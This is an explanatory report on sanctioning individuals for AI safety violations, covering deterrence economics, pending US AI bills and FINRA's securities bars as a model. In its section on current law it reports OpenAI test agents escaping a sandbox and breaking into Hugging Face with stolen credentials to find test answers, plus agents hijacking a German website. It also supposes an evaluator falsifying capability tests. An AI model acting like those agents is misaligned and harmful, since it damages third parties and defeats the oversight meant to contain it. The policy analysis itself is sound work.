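# Industry bans, debarment, clawbacks and supervised practice as sanctions on individuals for AI safety violations

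## What sanctions on individuals are meant to do

Sanctions on individuals for AI safety violations are penalties that a regulator, court or employer imposes on a person, rather than on their company, for breaking a safety rule in AI development. They range from a written reprimand to prison. Between these are loss of pay, supervised work and industry bans, which have long been used in finance, medicine and other regulated fields, but no established regime of this kind exists yet for people who build AI. The two main purposes are deterrence, which prevents violations through fear of the sanction, and incapacitation, which prevents a person from repeating a violation by removing their ability to do so.

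An AI safety violation is a breach of a legal duty, or of a safety commitment that the law makes binding, in building, testing, securing or releasing an AI system. This excludes breaches of promises that aren't legally binding, and harm that occurs even though everyone followed the rules. The most concerning violations would happen at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. Laws usually define these companies by how much computing power they use and how much money they spend. Many publish a safety framework, which states the risks they test for and what they will do when a model reaches a set threshold. If a statute requires a company to follow its framework, skipping a promised test is a violation.

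Several people might be held responsible for a single safety violation: an executive who approved the model's release, a safety officer who certified that the company followed its framework, an evaluator whose tests for dangerous capabilities the officer relied on, an engineer who switched off a safeguard or left the model's files open to theft, or an outside auditor who signed a report without checking it. The evaluator and the auditor matter more than their rank suggests. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Catastrophic Liability* that developers, or outside evaluators they hire, do most of the safety checking on these systems, so a false result may never be checked again.

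### The tools between a reprimand and prison

A reprimand is a formal finding of fault that doesn't affect the person's job or pay, though it may damage their reputation. A civil fine is paid from the person's own assets. Forfeiture cancels pay that the employer has promised but not yet delivered, such as unvested shares, which the employee will own only after a period of service. Clawback recovers pay that the person has already received.

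Other sanctions restrict a person's work. Supervised practice lets a person keep working under set conditions, such as a monitor, restricted duties or regular reports. A bar forbids a person from working in an industry or role, temporarily or permanently. Disqualification is a bar on serving as a director or senior officer of a company in any industry. Debarment excludes a person from government contracts, grants or programmes, or from working for firms that depend on a regulator's approval.

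### Why a fine on the company may not be enough

A company that pays for the harm it causes already has a reason to discipline careless staff, so a further penalty on the employee needs some justification. Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, justify one on the grounds that an employer's power to punish is limited. Dismissal is a weak deterrent for someone who can soon find another job, and a lawsuit recovers no more than the employee owns. An employee who worked in a team may also expect that nobody will trace the fault.

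In their numerical example, an accident would cause $500,000 of harm, and its probability is 4% if an employee is careless and 1% if the employee takes care. Taking care costs the employee the equivalent of $2,000 in effort and reduces expected harm by $15,000, so it is worthwhile. The company is liable for the full harm and uses its harshest penalty, withholding the employee's whole wage of $32,323 after an accident. This penalty is too weak, because carelessness raises the risk of losing the wage by only three percentage points. That adds about $970 to the employee's expected losses, which is less than the $2,000 cost of care. If the state adds a $100,000 fine, the expected loss from carelessness rises to about $4,000 and the employee takes care.

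The company benefits as well. Its cost per unit of output falls from $50,000 to $38,000, even though it must now pay higher wages to people who risk a fine, and to $37,000 if the state subtracts the employee's fine from the company's own bill. Raising the company's liability above the harm would not do the same work, because a company that expects to pay in full is already pressing its staff as hard as it can. (The exception is a company that has some chance of escaping liability, which should pay more when it is caught.)

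All of this assumes that the company can pay. Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) studied parties that cannot fully pay what they legally owe, and Friedman's *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025) applied the idea to AI. Friedman's benchmarks for a catastrophe are the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and Hurricane Katrina, which cost $125 billion. The largest technology groups might survive a $125 billion bill, but none could pay $16 trillion. Because a company can lose no more than it owns, it has too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes or to make its staff prevent them. Sanctions on individuals then have to make up for employer discipline that is too weak.

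Such an employer also has a motive to undo the sanction. In a later survey, *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, Polinsky and Shavell (2005) note that a company and its employee can shift a financial penalty between them by contract, so it may not matter which of the two the state fines. Companies usually do this through indemnification, a promise to reimburse staff for penalties they incur at work. The 1993 article accepts indemnification as long as the employee's and the company's liability add up to the harm. That condition fails when a catastrophe causes more harm than the company can pay for, which strengthens the case for limiting reimbursement. A ban is harder to shift than a fine, because the company can keep paying a barred engineer but cannot put the engineer back to work.

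There is also a gap between what staff stand to gain and what they stand to lose. An executive with a large shareholding profits if an early release goes well, but if it goes catastrophically, other shareholders and the public bear nearly all of the loss. Competition makes this worse. Friedman argues that the rewards for reaching the market first push each developer to spend less on safety than it would if it could trust its rivals to hold back too.

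Punishing employees still has drawbacks. Polinsky and Shavell warn that courts make mistakes, and that a person who fears a mistaken finding may take excessive precautions or avoid useful work. In an AI company, this would likely mean an evaluator who refuses to sign anything, or a capable candidate who declines the post of safety officer.

### Deterrence and the price of a ban

The economic account of deterrence goes back to Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968. Becker assumed that a person commits an offence when its expected benefit exceeds what the same time and effort would bring elsewhere. For someone who is indifferent to risk, a sanction therefore deters when

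p × S > G

- p is the chance that the person will be sanctioned;
- S is the loss the sanction would cause that person;
- G is what the person gains from the violation.

Becker compared punishments by converting them into money. The cost of a prison term, for example, is the prisoner's lost earnings, discounted to present value, plus a value for the lost freedom. The same method gives the monetary cost of an industry ban.

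Someone who earns $1 million a year more inside the AI industry than they could outside it would lose that amount each year under a five-year ban. If each loss is counted at the end of the year and discounted at 5%, the ban costs the person about $4.3 million in today's money. With a 10% chance of being sanctioned, the expected loss is $0.43 million, and the ban deters only violations that would bring the person less than that. To outweigh a gain of $2 million, the chance would have to rise to about 46%. A 20-year ban would cost about $12.5 million, slightly less than three times as much as a five-year ban, because later losses are discounted more.

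The formula should use the chance of a sanction as the person perceives it, which may be far from the true figure. NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary of research on ordinary crime from the research arm of the US Department of Justice, concludes that the certainty of being caught deters far more than the severity of the punishment. This may not carry over to AI staff. The summary attributes the weak effect of severity partly to criminals knowing little about the penalties they face, whereas an executive can ask a lawyer. In Becker's model, severity also deters risk-averse people more than certainty does, and salaried professionals may well be more risk-averse than burglars. Still, a severe penalty cannot make up for almost no enforcement. At a 1% chance of being sanctioned, the five-year ban has an expected cost of $43,000.

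The ban is a much weaker financial deterrent for an executive whose wealth has already vested. Suppose the executive owns $500 million in shares outright and would lose the same $1 million a year in pay. The ban still costs $4.3 million, less than 1% of that wealth. If skipping a safety test brings a release forward and lifts the share price by 1%, the executive gains $5 million, so even a certain ban would fail to deter. An executive who planned to retire anyway would lose almost no pay. These figures may understate the penalty, since some founders would give up a great deal to keep control of their companies. But a sanction meant to hurt such a person financially has to reduce the wealth they hold in shares, as a large fine or a clawback might.

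### Incapacitation, leakage and replacement

A ban can prevent harm even if it deters nobody. Polinsky and Shavell's 2005 survey describes incapacitation as removing people from positions in which they can cause harm, and gives the loss of a driving licence as an example alongside prison. Their rule, which draws on work Shavell published in 1987, is that incapacitation should continue for as long as the harm the person would otherwise cause exceeds the cost of holding them back. For a ban, that cost is mainly the value of the useful work the person would have done. This value could be high for a skilled safety researcher, which may favour supervised practice over exclusion.

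The length this rule gives does not depend on how likely offenders are to be caught. In one version of the model in *A Simple Model of Optimal Deterrence and Incapacitation* (Shavell, 2014), an offender gains 10 from a crime that does harm of 100, and each period in prison imposes a loss of 20 on the offender and costs the state 5. To deter everyone, the state must catch at least half of offenders. If it catches fewer than a fifth, it deters no one. Imprisoning those it does catch for two periods is still worthwhile, because the combined loss to the offender and the state is 50 and imprisonment prevents a net loss of 90. Where violations are hard to detect, as they may be inside a secretive AI company, incapacitation could therefore be a better argument for bans than deterrence.

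How much a particular ban prevents can be estimated roughly as

harm prevented ≈ r × H × T × (1 − L) × (1 − R)

- r is the number of times a year the person would be expected to repeat the violation;
- H is the average harm each time;
- T is the length of the ban in years;
- L is leakage, the share of the danger that moves with the person to similar work that the ban does not cover;
- R is replacement, the share of the remaining harm that a successor would cause anyway.

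Leakage depends on which activities the ban covers. If it covers only frontier developers, the person can still join a smaller company, a consultancy or a laboratory abroad. Replacement is an older worry in the economics of crime. Shavell credits the economist Isaac Ehrlich with the point that if the police imprison car thieves, the demand for stolen cars may draw in new ones. Similarly, if a manager at an AI company is banned for breaking a rule to meet a launch deadline, the successor may face the same deadline. Replacement should be low if the violation came from the manager's own dishonesty, but it could be close to complete if anyone in the post would have felt the same pressure. The two purposes overlap here, because a successor who has watched a predecessor lose a career may behave differently.

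These terms multiply, so one weak term can cancel most of the benefit of the others. In an invented example, a person has a 10% chance each year of repeating a violation that causes $50 million of harm each time. A five-year ban would prevent $25 million of expected harm before accounting for leakage and replacement. Leakage of 40% and replacement of 50% would reduce this to $7.5 million. If leakage were 90%, the ban would prevent only $1.25 million. The formula is crude, and nobody has good estimates of r or H for AI, but it shows what a regulator would need to find out.

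### Four levels of fault

Neither formula determines who deserves a sanction, and an evaluator's blame for the same faulty safety test can vary greatly. Suppose an evaluator wrongly reports that a model cannot help with a dangerous task. It is an honest error if the evaluator worked carefully and the testing software had a flaw that a competent colleague would also have missed. It is negligence if the evaluator omitted a check that a reasonable evaluator would have made. It is recklessness if the evaluator noticed that the results looked wrong and took the risk of signing anyway without good reason. It is a deliberate breach if the evaluator altered the results to keep the model below a threshold.

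The line between error and negligence depends on a standard of care, which is still forming in AI. Kierans and colleagues note that American courts ask what practice was reasonable, which may be stricter than what was common. In a 1932 case, a court found that a tugboat owner had breached the duty of care by not providing a working radio receiver. Many tugboats had none, but a receiver cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. Similarly, an AI company that skipped a test might not protect its staff by showing that its rivals skipped it too.

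Polinsky and Shavell's 1993 analysis supports holding employees to a negligence standard while making the company pay for all harm, regardless of fault. An employee who meets the standard escapes the penalty entirely, so a penalty of limited size induces more care than one imposed regardless of fault. Their model treats care as a quantity, however, and leaves out what the employee knew, which matters a good deal for bans. Someone who falsified results has weighed a gain against a risk, which is the choice deterrence is supposed to alter, and may well do it again. Negligence can come from poor training or an impossible workload, and supervised practice may correct it with less harm than a ban.

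Sanctions do little to deter honest errors, and they give people a reason to hide mistakes that others need to know about. Even for real violations, there is a case for leniency towards people who come forward. In an example from the 2005 survey, an offender who faces a 10% chance of a $1,000 fine has an expected loss of $100, so lowering the fine to $99 for those who confess would bring the violation to light with almost no loss of deterrence. Confession also allows earlier repair, which could be worth far more than the fine if a chemical tank is leaking or an AI model has been stolen. A regulator can likewise shorten a ban for people who confess, or offer them supervised practice instead.

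## What AI law does to individuals at present

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for other AI developers. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, the agents included an unreleased model running without its standard safety filters. They escaped from a sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, through a flaw in a server that handled software packages. They then targeted Hugging Face as a likely source of answers to the test they were taking, and got in with stolen credentials and a second flaw that had no fix yet.

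The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI first detected suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after it ended, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public a day later. Hugging Face counted more than 17,600 hacking actions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*. OpenAI and two independent research firms published their investigations on 26 August, according to Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. It is unclear whether OpenAI disciplined anyone.

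It is also hard to say who would have deserved punishment. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said the company saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. American computer-crime law mostly applies to people who intentionally enter a system without permission, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have meant the agents to do so. The engineers who built the sandbox may have made an honest error, since the flaw was previously unknown. A manager who approved the test without close monitoring might still have been negligent, or reckless if a colleague had warned of the danger. Telling these apart would take evidence about what each person knew at the time.

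### State laws

California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) have each enacted a law for frontier AI developers. All three laws rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

SB 53 allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to CCIA, a technology trade association. A large developer can face this penalty for failing to publish or follow its safety framework, for example. New York's RAISE Act, as first proposed, would have allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeat violations, but lawmakers later cut these ceilings to $1 million and $3 million. Both laws penalize the developer, and neither provides for fining or barring the executive whose decision led to the violation.

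A company fine indirectly affects executives who own shares, but a fine of this size costs them very little. If the executive in the earlier example, who holds $500 million in shares, owns 5% of the company, a $1 million fine would cost that executive about $50,000. Skipping a safety test and releasing a model early would bring in $5 million, so the executive would gain far more than they lost even if the state caught every violation.

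California came closer to holding individuals responsible in 2024 with a bill called SB 1047. An early draft, listed by LegiPlex as the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, required developers to determine before training a model whether they could make a "positive safety determination" about it. Early versions also required a senior officer to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. The bill's sponsor dropped the criminal penalty during negotiations, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the final bill.

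Certification makes it easier to trace a fault within a team, because it attaches one person's name to a claim that a prosecutor can check. But perjury requires a knowing falsehood, so an officer who signed carelessly would probably not have been guilty of it. Some critics objected to the whole bill. *California’s Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts* (2024), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, argued that the bill's requirements would seriously hinder AI development in California and encourage a patchwork of state rules.

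### The FRONTIER Act

Congress has not yet passed a comparable law, but a bill pending in committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026) would create penalties for individuals as well as companies, at least in an emergency (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. In a press release from Obernolte's office, Representative Erin Houchin cited that week's breakout as a reason to support the bill.

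The bill covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and gives larger companies more duties. A company that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, and taken in more than $50 million, must publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an outside auditor every year. A company that has spent more than $10 billion and taken in more than $5 billion must also accept continuing assessment by an independent verification organisation, a private body that the government licenses to judge whether the company's safeguards are adequate.

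| Conduct | Who can be penalised | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking the rules on safety frameworks, audits or incident reports | The developer | $1 million per violation per day |
| Operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement | A large developer | $10,000 per day |
| Denying a verifier access, or misleading the regulator about its findings | A very large developer | $1 million per violation per day |
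| Violating an emergency order | Anyone the order binds | $10 million per violation per day |
| Wilfully violating an emergency order, or directing someone else to | Any person | $1 million per violation, 10 years in prison, or both |

Only the company pays in the first three rows, but the penalty might still worry a large shareholder because it can grow every day. After 100 days, one violation could cost the company $100 million. The executive who owns 5% would bear $5 million of that, which cancels the gain from the early release. If the chance of detection were only 10%, the violation would have to last 1,000 days to have the same expected cost.

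The daily penalty also applies to late incident reports. A developer must report a critical safety incident, such as losing control of a model, within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it occurred. OpenAI might have met this deadline for the Hugging Face incident, since it went public two days after detecting suspicious activity. But Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, relays a Reuters report that OpenAI agents hijacked a German website in May and that company officials kept quiet for weeks after learning of it. If they waited three weeks to report a loss of control, the company would owe up to $18 million under the bill, but the officials would owe nothing.

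The bill requires some individuals to sign certifications, but they work for outside firms. A lead auditor must certify the results of the yearly audit. At the verification organisation, a lead partner must certify that the assessment is accurate, that it omits nothing material and that the organisation has no conflicts of interest. The bill attaches no personal fine to either signature. A verification organisation that breaks the rules can lose its licence, but it is immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. The signature could still matter because general federal law makes it a crime to knowingly give the government false information, and prosecutors would know from the signature whom to question first.

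The bill does not require any officer of the developer to certify anything. The auditor must examine whether the company has given senior staff responsibility for the framework and enough power to carry it out, but the bill sets no penalty for those staff if the framework fails. This is a significant gap, because an internal evaluator could falsify a test that the outside auditor then relies on, and the company would pay the fine.

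### Emergency orders and the people they bind

Personal penalties begin once the Secretary of Commerce issues an emergency order suspending or restricting work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The order binds the developer, its affiliates and anyone else who knows about it and acts "in concert or participation" with them. If the Secretary suspended a model that could soon help someone release a dangerous pathogen, an engineer who knew of the order but kept the model running for three days could face civil penalties of up to $30 million. A manager who wilfully told the engineer to do so could go to prison.

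Few engineers could pay $30 million, so raising the maximum monetary penalty beyond a certain point adds no deterrence. The penalty clauses also don't stop the company from reimbursing the engineer. A prison sentence is harder to pass on to the company, and for a wealthy executive it is probably the only penalty in the bill that money couldn't offset.

These penalties would rarely apply. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The Hugging Face breach would not have justified an order unless the Secretary also found an imminent danger on that scale. Even then, staff would face punishment only for what they did after the order arrived, and the company would remain responsible for the mistakes that created the danger.

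One clause could allow something close to a temporary bar. The Secretary may restrict a model's development or use "by or with respect to particular persons", which might mean customers but could also cover a developer's own staff. If so, the Secretary could keep a particular engineer away from a dangerous model as a precaution, with no finding of fault. The restriction would end with the order. A provisional order expires within 45 days and a final one after 90, although the Secretary can renew a final order. The engineer could still work on unrelated models in the meantime, so the order would do little to keep them out of AI development.

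The July version would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers in frontier-AI transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. The Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says this clause is aimed at laws such as SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. It would probably have prevented a state from requiring executives to certify their company's safety disclosures. Representative Lori Trahan, who led the bill with Obernolte, has since revised it. The new version leaves stronger state laws in place, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer. Under that version, states could try personal sanctions before Congress does. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill.

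### Newer federal proposals

Two other bills would give the government more control over models. The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December 2026, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy have published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, which would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three main bills.

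The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which describes the Hugging Face breach well. The company would pay, but the prospect of paying for its agents' break-ins might lead it to discipline careless employees. That incentive would still be too weak for a catastrophe that costs more than the company owns. The draft would also let a federal agency limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight. Most of the draft would take effect only after 18 months.

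The government's power to approve releases under the MONITOR Act could let it influence who does safety work. An agency might, for instance, refuse approval until a company replaced an evaluator who had falsified results. British financial regulators have a more direct power, since they approve many senior managers individually. An AI agency would need clear legal authority to do the same. Informal pressure to remove someone would give that person less chance to answer the accusation than a formal hearing would.

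Several other proposals also concentrate on models and companies:

- A House "kill switch" bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*.
- Senate negotiators have worked on a draft that would put a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, as reported by Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
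- A House Democrat's draft would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.
- Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a ban on artificial superintelligence.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft is much weaker than the July FRONTIER Act and could make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they are now.

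### The argument over personal liability

At the end of September 2026, leaders of several of the largest AI companies signed an accord at the White House, promising internal risk controls, independent audits and board oversight of safety. The accord is voluntary, so breaking it would not by itself be a safety violation as this report uses the term. *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change* (Tsetis, 2026) welcomes the accord but argues that executives should personally face legal consequences.

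Giorgos Tsetis co-founded Nutrafol, which sells hair-growth supplements, and invests in Anthropic and xAI. In an essay, he argues that AI executives can make billions from decisions that endanger other people while risking nothing personally, and that companies treat fines as an ordinary expense. Executives can be personally liable for misstating revenue to investors but face no similar threat for releasing a dangerous system. Tsetis also describes how liability changed the way Nutrafol worked. A checklist covers only known risks, but a leader who is personally liable looks for others, wants to hear bad news early and is more willing to delay a product.

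This last claim rests on one founder's experience, in an industry whose products are much easier to test than a frontier model. The investments could bias the argument in either direction. Liability might slow companies that Tsetis partly owns, but the essay also suggests it would win them public trust, as it did for Nutrafol. The claim that nobody at the top is accountable is slightly too strong, because ordinary law still applies. Someone injured by an executive's own negligence can sometimes sue that person, though plaintiffs usually prefer to sue the company, which has more money.

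Tsetis's essay proposes consequences for leaders who knowingly release seriously risky systems, ignore or underfund their safety teams, or hide problems from regulators and the public, rather than for every failure. Most of this conduct is reckless or deliberate, which is where the case for deterrence is strongest. Underfunding is harder to judge, because no AI law says how much a company should spend on safety, and a budget that looks reckless after a disaster may have seemed reasonable when the board approved it.

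This uncertainty supports the case against personal liability. Polinsky and Shavell's warning about mistaken findings applies more strongly when the rules are unsettled, because even a careful executive may not know what the law requires. A person who loses a career for misreading a new rule may never recover it, whereas a company can usually absorb a fine for the same mistake. AEI argues that mandatory transparency should come first because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

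Personal liability might also make staff less open about failures. OpenAI's published timeline shows that it missed the Hugging Face intrusion for days. Employees who feared a personal penalty might have refused to help reconstruct what happened, or followed a lawyer's advice to write down as little as possible. But the absence of personal penalties did not prevent the silence over the German website.

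Lawmakers could reduce both problems by starting with penalties for knowingly making false safety statements and for deliberately hiding incidents. A court could judge these acts without deciding how safe a model should have been or how much a company should have spent. Such penalties probably wouldn't have applied to anyone for the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed soon after detecting it. The penalties might have applied to the officials who kept the German incident quiet, if the law had required them to report it and they had known that.

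## Bars from the securities industry

Stockbrokers who deceive customers or hide evidence from investigators can already lose the right to work in their industry. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) imposes many of these bars. It is a private non-profit that oversees American brokerage firms under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets. FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026) counts about 3,200 member firms and 630,000 registered people. In 2025 FINRA barred 187 people, or roughly one for every 3,400 registered, and suspended another 235.

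### How FINRA bars a person

Federal law requires most firms that trade securities for customers to belong to FINRA. Their salespeople must pass an exam and register through the firm that employs them. The firm files one form when a person joins and another when they leave, so FINRA knows where each registered person works. A bar forbids a person from associating with any member firm in any capacity, which rules out back-office jobs as well as sales. The SEC can also bar people and has a procedure for readmitting them later, but FINRA's own bars are in principle permanent (Tierney 2024, *Reconsidering Securities Industry Bars*).

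A case may start with a customer's complaint, a routine inspection or a report from the broker's employer. If investigators find enough evidence, the broker can settle by accepting a sanction, often without admitting the findings. If the broker doesn't settle, the case goes to a hearing panel, which can include people from member firms. The panel can censure, fine, suspend or bar the broker.

Panels consult FINRA's Sanction Guidelines, which give a range of penalties for each type of violation. An older guideline recommends a fine of $2,500 to $73,000 and a suspension of ten business days to three months for brokers who break the rules on borrowing from customers. If aggravating factors predominate, the panel can consider a suspension of up to two years or a bar. The panel looks at, for example, the customer's age and financial experience and whether the broker hid the loan from the firm.

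Some factors can only make a penalty heavier. ThinkAdvisor's *Looking for Leniency From FINRA?* (2018) says that a long clean record earns no credit because FINRA expects everyone to follow the rules. The version of FINRA's *General Principles Applicable to all Sanction Determinations* that applied until February 2019 also let a panel consider a bar in any egregious case, whatever the guideline for that violation recommended. An AI regulator could write similar guidance, in which the penalty for altering test results to hide a dangerous capability might start near a bar, while the penalty for carelessly omitting a check might start with a short suspension.

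A barred person can appeal to a higher body within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. In disciplinary cases, the SEC can reduce or cancel a sanction that it finds "excessive or oppressive". It sent one bar back to FINRA after finding that FINRA had treated a broker who refused to answer some questions as if he had refused to testify at all. Appeals can take years. In February 2020, a FINRA hearing panel barred a Florida broker for ignoring requests for documents and testimony (*Department of Enforcement v. Robert Juan Escobio*). FINRA's appeal body upheld the bar in March 2021, and the SEC upheld it in 2023.

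Anyone can look up a broker on BrokerCheck, FINRA's free website. It lists past employers, customer disputes and sanctions, and generally keeps the record for ten years after the person leaves the industry. Prospective employers and customers can therefore see that FINRA has barred a broker.

### Bars for refusing to cooperate

FINRA has no subpoena power and cannot go to court to collect its fines. It relies instead on Rule 8210, which requires registered people to hand over documents and testify on request. If someone doesn't respond, FINRA can start an expedited proceeding, which has fewer steps than a disciplinary case. The person has 21 days to comply or request a hearing before a suspension begins. If they still do nothing for three months, the suspension automatically becomes a bar. On appeal, the SEC checks that FINRA had its facts right and followed its own rules, but it doesn't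 consider whether the penalty was proportionate.

An expedited bar can be premature. FINRA barred one broker in August 2024, about three months after opening an expedited proceeding, but later withdrew the bar. After a fuller proceeding over the same requests, a hearing panel barred him again, according to FINRA (2026). He did not work for a member firm between the two bars.

Refusals to provide information account for a large share of all bars. Tierney gathered 8,833 entries from FINRA's list of people barred between 1999 and 2023, and used a text search to find the reasons in the two-thirds of entries that gave any detail. Almost four-fifths of those bars involved an alleged failure to provide information, and in recent years the share exceeded 85%. In *Working on the Front Lines of Investor Protection*, Hopper, FINRA's head of enforcement, said in 2020 that more than a third of the enforcement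 cases that ended in a bar over the previous two years had involved Rule 8210. Tierney's figure may be much higher because it also includes expedited proceedings. The text search would also have picked up cases in which a broker both stole money and refused to answer questions.

Hopper defends these bars on the grounds that FINRA often suspects fraud or theft when it sends the request. If a broker stops cooperating early, FINRA makes no finding about the original conduct. If refusing to cooperate brought a lighter penalty than theft, brokers who had stolen would have a reason to refuse. The SEC has accepted a similar argument and upheld a bar on a broker who, on a lawyer's advice, had refused to testify. But the practice also makes the record less informative, because some of these people had probably committed serious fraud, while others may have left the industry and ignored the letters.

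A duty to answer questions would be useful after an AI incident, when investigators need to know who had received a warning and who approved a test. A government agency could not copy FINRA's Rule 8210 exactly, because the US Constitution prohibits the government from forcing people to incriminate themselves. Courts have generally not applied that prohibition to FINRA, since it is a private body. An AI agency could instead subpoena documents and bar people who lied or destroyed evidence.

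Apart from refusals, most bars are for serious dishonesty. In ThinkAdvisor's *Here's What Gets Brokers Barred, According to FINRA* (2022), FINRA official Kelly said that stealing from customers and cheating on a qualification exam usually lead to a bar. Tierney found that bars were less common for selling unsuitable investments, unless the broker had also broken other rules. FINRA thus reserves its harshest penalty mostly for deliberate breaches and punishes many cases of poor judgment with fines and suspensions.

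| Year | People barred | People suspended |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 246 | 375 |
| 2021 | 269 | 386 |
| 2022 | 227 | 328 |
| 2023 | 178 | 257 |
| 2024 | 182 | 354 |
| 2025 | 187 | 235 |

The figures up to 2024 come from FINRA's *Key Statistics*. Suspensions fell by a third in 2025, while the number of bars barely changed. FINRA also filed about 23% fewer formal disciplinary actions than in 2024, according to a law firm's count reported in InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA’s ire* (2026). FINRA may have cut back mainly on less serious cases.

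### What happens after misconduct

Employers also punish misconduct, but other employers undo part of the punishment. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) found that 7% of American financial advisers had a misconduct record, rising to more than 15% at some of the largest firms. About a third of advisers with records were repeat offenders. The data covered 1.2 million people between 2005 and 2015, according to PLANADVISER's *Many Advisers With Misconduct Records Are Reemployed*.

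About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct. In a draft of the same study, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016) found that 44% of them returned to work in financial services, usually described as within a year. So out of 100 advisers with new misconduct, about 50 would keep their jobs and 22 would find new ones, leaving 28 outside the industry. They also found that people with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. That is a strong reason to watch them more closely, but it doesn't prove that removing them all would be worthwhile, because most commit no new recorded misconduct in a given year.

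Public records may restrain some of this repeat offending. But brokers can ask an arbitrator to expunge a complaint, which deletes it from BrokerCheck. *Deleting Misconduct* (Honigsberg and Jacob, 2021) identified 6,660 requests between 2007 and 2016, covering about 12% of the allegations that customers and firms had reported. Arbitrators granted 84% of the requests they decided on the merits. Yet brokers with earlier expungements were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to commit new misconduct, so many of the deleted complaints were probably real warnings.

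That comparison alone can't show that deletion caused harm, because brokers who seek it may be unusually risky to begin with. Honigsberg and Jacob therefore relied on the random assignment of arbitrators to brokers. Some arbitrators are more lenient than others, so similar brokers can get different results by chance. Brokers who won an expungement this way were more likely to reoffend than those who lost, and they had better careers in the long run. A clean record may have made them less afraid of being caught, or kept them in jobs where they could offend. Either way, an AI register would be less useful if people could easily erase true findings from it.

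### Firms that collect people with bad records

Advisers who lose a job after misconduct often move to smaller and less prestigious firms. Some firms employ many of them, and a firm that profits from risky selling has little reason to control them. FINRA can respond with heightened supervision, in which the employer writes a plan for watching one person more closely. A named manager might check that person's trades and messages every day, or call customers to confirm that they understood what they bought. Since 2022, FINRA's guidelines have also listed heightened scrutiny of individuals or departments among the sanctions it can require of a firm, according to Mondaq's *Six Takeaways From FINRA's Revised Sanction Guidelines*.

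Heightened supervision resembles the conditions that medical boards place on doctors, but the person's employer does the supervising. That works poorly if the employer is part of the problem. FINRA's Rule 4111, in force since 2022, therefore targets the firm. Each year FINRA compares firms of similar size and looks for those whose staff have far more misconduct on their records. A firm that exceeds FINRA's thresholds gets one chance to fall below them by dismissing staff, whom it cannot rehire for a year. Otherwise FINRA can require it to deposit money that it cannot withdraw without permission, or impose other conditions on its business.

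The deposit partly addresses the risk that a company can't pay for the harm it causes. It also makes hiring someone with a bad record more expensive, but a firm can still hire a person who seems to have changed. An AI regulator could use a similar rule if a small developer staffed its safety team with people who had lost jobs elsewhere for falsifying tests. The regulator would first need a record of those people. It would also need enough companies for a meaningful comparison, and because there are only a handful of frontier developers, it would probably have to set a fixed threshold instead.

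### Leakage into insurance

A FINRA bar does not cover the sale of insurance, which the states regulate, even though many retirement products sold as insurance rise and fall in value with the stock market. In 2017, FINRA permanently barred an adviser for offences that included fabricating documents, which he denied. Nearly five years later, while his appeal to the SEC was pending, he still held a licence to sell insurance in North Carolina.

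To find out how common such moves are, Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson (2022), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and the Persistence of Financial Misconduct*, matched BrokerCheck with records from other regulators. Between 2010 and 2020, 395,887 people left FINRA's oversight. About 34% of them still held a licence to give financial advice or sell related products under another regulator. Those who continued in insurance had especially poor records: 12% had committed serious misconduct, compared with 5% of FINRA brokers. (Serious misconduct here includes regulatory sanctions and dismissal after an allegation, but not settlements with customers.)

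The next table gives the chance of new misconduct in a single year, depending on whether the person already had a serious record.

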